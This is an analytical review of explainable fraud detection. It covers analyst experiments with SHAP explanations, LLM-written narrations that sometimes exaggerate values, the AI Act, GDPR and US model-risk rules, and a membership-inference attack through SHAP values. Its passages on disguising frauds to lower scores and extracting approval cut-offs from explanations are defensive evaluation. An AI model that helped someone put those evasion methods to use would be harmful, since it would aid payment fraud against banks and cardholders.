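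The score still does worst after this adjustment, so the fraud rate doesn't fully explain the conflict. The analysts may have behaved differently in a sample where half the payments were fraudulent, since they were used to seeing far less fraud. They also had to guess on hard cases in the first experiment, while in the second they could escalate them, and the researchers counted every escalated payment as correctly decided. The remaining difference may be due to chance.

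Neither experiment had enough frauds to measure recall well. With a fraud rate of 15%, each condition of the second experiment contained about 75 frauds. Recall was 11 percentage points lower with SHAP than with the score alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 27 points to a gain of about 5. That range includes losses large enough to matter a great deal to a merchant.

Another problem is that every analyst in both experiments saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations. Anything that changed along the way, such as practice or boredom, therefore looks like an effect of the added information. In the second experiment, analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then.

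The second experiment also used the same people as the first, so it is not an independent check. Thousands of reviews by three analysts can show how those three work, but not how much analysts differ. A new recruit might get more from an explanation than someone who already knows the usual signs of fraud.

### Explanations written by language models

Some banks now have a language model turn SHAP values into sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system screens for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but three full-time analysts can investigate only about 100. An early version showed charts of SHAP values, which the analysts found slow to interpret. The current version gives the ten largest SHAP values to a language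 model, which writes a short list of warning signs.

The analysts said that the text made cases easier to review, but the researchers didn't compare the analysts' speed or accuracy with and without it. After the bank introduced the system, the share of alerts that turned out to be real mules rose from 61% with the old handwritten rules to 89% with the new detection model, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the text.

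The language model's text also contained mistakes. Evaluators gave the chosen model 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 20 confirmed cases. A common error across the three models tested was exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns more generally that such text may be plausible without reflecting how the fraud model works.

The best controlled evidence comes from people who aren't fraud analysts. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 members of the public to predict people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. All of them saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy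 (p = 0.44). People who read neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. However, the language model was explaining its own predictions, not the SHAP values of a separate model.

Explanations also take time to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of feature importance as with no explanation, and 4.0 times as long with a written description. This casts doubt on the claim that written explanations speed up reviews, although analysts who read hundreds of them might learn to skim.

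There is some evidence that explanations help people recognise scam messages, which are easier for a layperson to judge than payment records. In a survey of 200 people in *FraudShield* (2026), 97% recognised a scam message when suspicious passages were highlighted, compared with 76% without highlighting. The figures cover only scams, so they don't show whether highlighting also makes people suspicious of genuine messages.

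In *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) plan to measure how explanations and accuracy affect users' trust. Measuring trust isn't enough, because in the second analyst experiment confidence rose without any improvement in decisions. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) automate more of the review with an assistant that investigates card-fraud alerts and writes a report on each. An analyst who approves these reports would still have to decide when to disagree with them.

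### When an attacker has fooled the model

Analysts never see an attack that gets fully past the model, but they can see one that partly succeeds. At the merchant in the two experiments, a fraud that would have scored 700 might score 560 after the thief changes the amount and time. The system would then send it to an analyst instead of declining it.

An explanation could help the analyst here by showing large contributions in opposite directions. It could also mislead the analyst, because the features the thief changed would appear in green as reasons to approve. In a house-price experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), showing people SHAP values tended to pull their estimates towards the model's. If the same happens with payments, explanations would make analysts more likely to repeat the model's mistake.

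The closest test of whether explanations help fraud analysts is *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used language models in place of human readers. The models read written explanations of SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. When the inputs were abnormal, the explanations made the models worse at noticing that the forecast was unreliable, by making the inputs seem reasonable. Whether human analysts would react the same way is unknown.

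Researchers who study attacks have mostly guessed at what analysts notice. Cartella and colleagues designed attacks on a credit dataset to avoid the fields they assumed a human investigator would check. Across 82 loan applications, one attack then changed 214 such fields instead of 592, or about three per application instead of seven. They call the results less perceptible, but didn't show them to any investigators. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) points out that nobody had compared measures of how noticeable an attack is with human judgement.

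A direct test would mix genuine payments, ordinary frauds and disguised frauds, all with scores in the review range. To disguise a fraud, researchers should change only what a thief controls and then recompute the aggregated features. Otherwise, analysts might spot the disguised frauds as impossible records. No analyst should see both the original and disguised versions of the same fraud. Each analyst would work under every condition (data, score, real explanation, fake explanation and written explanation), in an order randomized for each analyst.

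The main result would be analysts' recall on disguised frauds compared with their recall on ordinary ones. If explanations improve recall on ordinary frauds but reduce it on disguised ones, a bank would catch more fraud on ordinary days but less during an attack. The testers should also report money lost and genuine payments declined, and keep review time separate from any escalation penalty. A further round could use an adaptive attacker who knows which explanation the analyst will see and chooses changes that make it look reassuring.

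Such a test would need far more reviews than either earlier experiment. Each condition would need about 385 disguised frauds to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 50% to 40% at the 5% significance level. If 5% of the reviewed payments are disguised frauds, each condition would need 7,700 reviews, or about 107 hours of work at 50 seconds per review. Comparing the effect on disguised frauds with the effect on ordinary ones would take more reviews, and the reviews should come from dozens of analysts at several companies. Raising the share of frauds would save time, but analysts who expect more fraud may review differently, which is one of the problems with the 2021 experiment.

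## What the law requires to be explained, and what explanations give away

Customers whose payments a bank blocks, and the auditors and supervisors who check its models, may also want explanations. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category, although vendors often tell banks that the Act makes fraud models high-risk and requires them to be explainable. The US guidance on model risk, which changed in April 2026, sets no enforceable standard. But EU data-protection law can entitle a customer to an explanation when a bank blocks a payment automatically. Explanations can also give information away. In a study from August 2026, an attacker who saw a fraud model's SHAP values could tell whether a payment had been in the training data 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

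### Whether fraud models are high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those used for purposes listed in its Annex III. Ailoitte's *Credit, fraud, KYC*, a vendor's page for financial firms, describes credit scoring, fraud scoring and customer identity checks as "all high-risk under Annex III". Morris implies the same about fraud detection by citing the Act's rules for high-risk systems as a reason to explain fraud alerts.

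Point 5(b) of Annex III to the EU AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, but leaves out those used for "detecting financial fraud". A model that only scores card payments for fraud would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception, because it doesn't assess whether anyone can repay a loan. The exception matters more for systems used in lending, such as one that looks for forged income statements in loan applications.

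According to *Recital 58* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), credit scoring is on the list because credit scores determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and can discriminate against some groups. The recital also excludes fraud detection, without giving a reason. The distinction isn't obvious, since a wrongly frozen card also cuts someone off from their money. The recital's exclusion is narrower than the annex's, because it covers only fraud-detection systems "provided for by Union law". A recital can help a court interpret the Act but can't override its articles and annexes.

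The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, don't repeat that condition. Under the draft, the exception applies if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, and the system stays outside point 5(b) even if the bank later uses its output in a credit assessment. Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change it.

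The table shows how the draft and the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* apply to systems like those in the experiments and to some closely related systems.

| What the system does | High-risk under point 5 of Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Scores card payments for fraud | No |
| Looks for forged documents in loan applications | No, if detecting fraud is its main purpose |
| Predicts default to decide on ordinary consumer loans | Yes |
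| Screens for money laundering | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Checks whether health insurance claims are valid | No |
| Prices health or life insurance and also looks for fraud | Yes, though a fraud detector that is a distinct system of its own is not |
| Flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits | Yes |

A model like those trained on the Lending Club data would therefore be high-risk if a bank used it to grant consumer loans, while the bank's card-fraud model would not be. If the bank merged the two, it could lose the exception for fraud detection.

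### The duties that remain, and the new timetable

Fraud models are still subject to the Act's general rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists those already in force. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain AI practices and required organisations to develop their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendments softened the staff requirement. Transparency rules for chatbots and artificial media have applied since August 2026. A bank whose chatbot asks a customer about a suspicious payment may have to disclose that the customer is talking to a machine, but this rule doesn't require the bank to explain the fraud score.

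The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* lists only one of them, the standard on quality management, as published by October 2026. The last group of high-risk rules, for AI in regulated products, applies from August 2028. For a bank, the postponement mostly affects its credit-scoring models.

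Even if a bank's fraud detection system were classed as high-risk, the Act wouldn't require the bank to use SHAP or LIME. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't prescribe a method for either.

### When a bank blocks a payment automatically

The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely unaffected (Article 2(7) of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The GDPR applies to fraud models whenever they process personal data, whether or not the AI Act classifies them as high-risk.

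Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a system makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree. Freezing someone's only account on the day the rent is due probably meets that test, while declining a €600 camera purchase probably doesn't if the customer can pay with another card. The GDPR doesn't set an amount of money or length of time at which an effect becomes significant.

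A bank may make such decisions automatically if a contract with the customer makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the purposes a law may authorise. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

Sending the payment to an analyst takes the decision outside Article 22 only if the analyst has a real influence on it, which an analyst who confirms every block the model recommends does not. A company that supplies only the score may still fall under Article 22. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a payment company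 whose fraud score a bank follows automatically.

Article 15 adds the right to an explanation. After an Article 22 decision, the customer can request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

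The Court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, isn't enough. The Court said it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

A bank that sent a blocked customer a list of SHAP values would probably fail this test, particularly if only its engineers understood the feature names. The kind of explanation the Court suggested calls for a counterfactual, because SHAP values don't show how the score would change if a feature changed.

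The ruling also limits companies' ability to refuse an explanation by citing trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret.

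C-203/22 concerned credit, and the Court did not decide what a bank may withhold because the information would help criminals. The GDPR lets national laws restrict the right of access to prevent and detect crime, so the answer may differ between countries. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank that blocks a card on suspicion of fraud must tell the customer and give the reasons, unless doing so would compromise objectively justified security reasons or break another law. A bank can therefore have good grounds for a less detailed explanation, but the confidentiality of its model is unlikely to be enough alone.

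### What US supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on bank models for fifteen years, and many articles on explainable fraud detection still cite it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including their 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

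SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

The guidance covers a fraud model based on boosted trees but not a simple handwritten blocking rule, because it excludes rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI, so if a US bank used a language model to turn SHAP values into text, as OCBC does in Singapore, the guidance would cover the fraud model but not the language model. The agencies expect banks to decide which controls suit such tools.

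The guidance describes testing in general terms. It suggests comparing different assumptions and methods, checking the quality of the inputs, and testing models on data they weren't trained on, including data from a later period. The more complex a model is and the more depends on it, the more rigorously banks should test it. Qualified people normally validate a model by examining it critically before the bank first uses it. The bank then compares the model's outputs with what happened and keeps monitoring its performance. These principles also apply to models from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code or data.

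The guidance mentions explanations only once, briefly. It says that a bank assessing whether a model's design is sound may find "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models more practical than evaluating the theory behind it. The sections on testing and validation don't name SHAP or LIME, set a level of fidelity or stability, or mention deliberate attacks. A bank could follow every suggestion in those sections without testing how its fraud model handles a disguised payment. Testers could still justify such a test under the guidance's broader principle that a bank should understand a model's limitations.

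*Managing explanations* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, examines explainability from the supervisors' side. It observes that existing guidance on model risk often covers explainability only implicitly. It also warns that SHAP and LIME, two common methods for explaining complex models, can give inaccurate or unstable explanations. It therefore suggests that supervisors accept models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank manages the risks. The paper sets no rules, but it gives little support to the idea that attaching SHAP values to a fraud score satisfies a supervisor. Tests on fraud models have also found weaknesses in both methods.

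### Guessing which payments trained the model

*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* tests whether an attacker can use a fraud model's SHAP values for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the model's training data. For example, knowing that a payment was used to train one bank's model could reveal that the cardholder is a customer there.

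The attack is possible because a model that has partly memorised its training data scores those records differently from new ones. Suppose it gives a fraud from its training data a score of 0.99 (log-odds of about 4.6) and a very similar new fraud a score of 0.80 (about 1.4). A record's SHAP values must add up to the difference between its score and the average score, so they will be larger overall for the memorised fraud. An attacker who has seen enough examples can learn to recognise the difference.

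The researchers used 10,000 online payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset, half of them fraudulent, and trained boosted trees on 8,000. They then gave the attacker the SHAP values of 2,000 payments from the training data and 2,000 others. The attacker trained a separate boosted-tree model on 70% of these, labelled by whether each payment was in the training data, and used it to predict the labels of the rest.

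The study tested one model trained on all the data together and three versions of federated learning, a method for banks that don't want to pool their records. Three simulated banks each trained a model on their own payments and then combined the models. The first version had no protection beyond this. The second added random noise to the SHAP values, which is the protection the study proposes. The third added noise to the models themselves.

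| System | Attacker's accuracy | PR-AUC of the fraud model | Top ten features kept | Rank correlation with original explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central model | 61.67% | 0.901 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Federated | 51.58% | 0.899 | 100% | 0.980 |
| Federated, noise in the SHAP values | 49.75% | 0.899 | 80% | 0.793 |
| Federated, noise in the models | 49.92% | 0.504 | 70% | 0.762 |

The attacker was right about 740 of 1,200 test payments, compared with the 600 expected from guessing, so the central model does leak information, but the leak is modest. The test also favoured the attacker, because the researchers deliberately tuned the central model to memorise and the attacker already knew the correct answer for 2,800 payments.

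Half of the payments used to test the attack came from the training data. If only 1% had, and the attacker were equally accurate on payments inside and outside the training data, about 1.6% of the payments the attacker identified as training data would actually be from it. That is better than the 1% expected from picking payments at random, but of little use for learning about one person.

The study also doesn't show how much of the leak comes from the explanations. An attacker who has every SHAP value and the average score can add them up to get the fraud score, and memorised payments may stand out by their score alone. The researchers cite earlier work in which explanations and predictions together leaked more than predictions alone, but they didn't run the attack with only the scores. Without that comparison, a bank can't tell whether sharing scores but withholding SHAP values would protect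 anyone.

### What the protection achieves and costs

Adding noise to the SHAP values left the fraud model's PR-AUC unchanged at 0.899, because the model had already produced its scores. Adding noise to the models themselves lowered PR-AUC to 0.504, which is about what random scores would get on data with equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments.

The evidence that noise in the SHAP values improves privacy is much weaker. With 1,200 test payments, an attacker who guesses at random will be between about 47.2% and 52.8% accurate in 95% of tests. The attack on the unprotected federated system was 51.58% accurate, already within that range. The noise reduced correct guesses from about 619 to 597, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers didn't add noise to the SHAP values of the central model, the only one with a clear leak, so the experiment can't show whether the protection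 works where a bank would need it.

The protection borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much an output can reveal about its input. For any two inputs that the guarantee covers, the probability of getting a particular output can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and the study's value of 1.2 gives a factor of about 3.3. The researchers first shrink any set of SHAP values whose vector length exceeds 0.8, then add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of

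b = Δf / ε

where Δf is the most that the output can change between two inputs.

If Δf is 0.8, as the paper's description suggests, the scale is 0.67 and the guarantee is much weaker than it appears. For Laplace noise, Δf must be the largest possible sum of the changes across all features. With 40 features and a maximum length of 0.8, that sum can reach 2 × 0.8 × √40, or about 10.1. An ε of 1.2 would then require a scale of about 8.4, nearly 13 times as large.

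Even at the smaller noise scale, an analyst who saw the protected explanation of a single payment might be looking mostly at noise. A scale of 0.67 gives each feature noise with a standard deviation of about 0.94, while 40 SHAP values with a total length of 0.8 have a typical size of at most 0.13. The study's finding that eight of the top ten features survive therefore probably describes averages over many payments. The noisy values also no longer add up to the score, so an auditor loses a simple check for errors.

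The paper reports other limits. Its results come from a single run with one set of random noise, and its attacker didn't retrain on noisy explanations, as an adaptive attacker would. In earlier runs, the researchers used one rule to shrink the explanations of training payments and another for all other payments, and the attacker's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 52%. Even 20% is a serious leak, because an attacker who notices it can reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time. The final version uses one rule for both groups.

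### Explanations for customers, analysts and auditors

The main danger in explaining a decision to a customer is that the customer may be the thief. A thief whose payment is declined learns only that it failed, but an explanation of the kind the Court suggested, such as "we would have approved this purchase below €400", also shows how to get the next one approved. Without the explanation, a thief could need ten attempts to find a cut-off among 1,024 possible amounts, and might lose a card with each decline. The explanation reveals the cut-off at once, although the cut-off may be different for another card or shop.

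Less precise explanations probably reveal much less. In the 2020 Milan experiment, knowing the bank's list of features barely helped the attacker, while an attacker with full knowledge of the model got every theft through. Telling a customer that the bank blocked a payment because of an unfamiliar device and an unusually large amount is closer to revealing the feature list than the full model. No experiment in this field appears to have measured how much customer explanations help an attacker, so a bank has to judge how precise to be.

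A bank can also control who receives the explanation. Someone who has only a stolen card number can't easily pass the identity checks for a data request, so the bank can show "declined" at checkout and explain the decision after confirming who is asking. This works less well against the account takeovers in the Milan studies, where the thief can read the victim's messages from the bank. In those cases, the bank should use a channel the thief is unlikely to control, such as a call to a number that hasn't changed recently.

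Analysts need more detail because they have to check the exact facts behind an alert. They already have access to the customer's records, so showing them SHAP values for the payments they review adds little privacy risk. A dishonest analyst could still collect explanations to learn how the model behaves. The bank can limit this by keeping the values inside its case-review system and recording who looks at them.

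Auditors and supervisors need the most information. To check a set of SHAP values, an auditor needs the model, the background payments, the program's settings and explanations for thousands of payments. The attacker in the leakage study had nearly the same information. The explanations would also help someone build a surrogate model, since each one gives a number for every feature instead of a single approval or decline.

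Adding noise to the explanations is a poor solution, because the auditor has to check whether they are accurate. A bank can instead let auditors work on its own systems and take away only the results, such as recall on disguised frauds or the share of explanations that change between runs. Banks that share a federated model face a harder problem, since each may want to inspect explanations based partly on data about its competitors' customers. They could exchange explanations averaged over many payments and keep those of individual payments at the bank that received them, although averages over small groups can still reveal something about the people in them.
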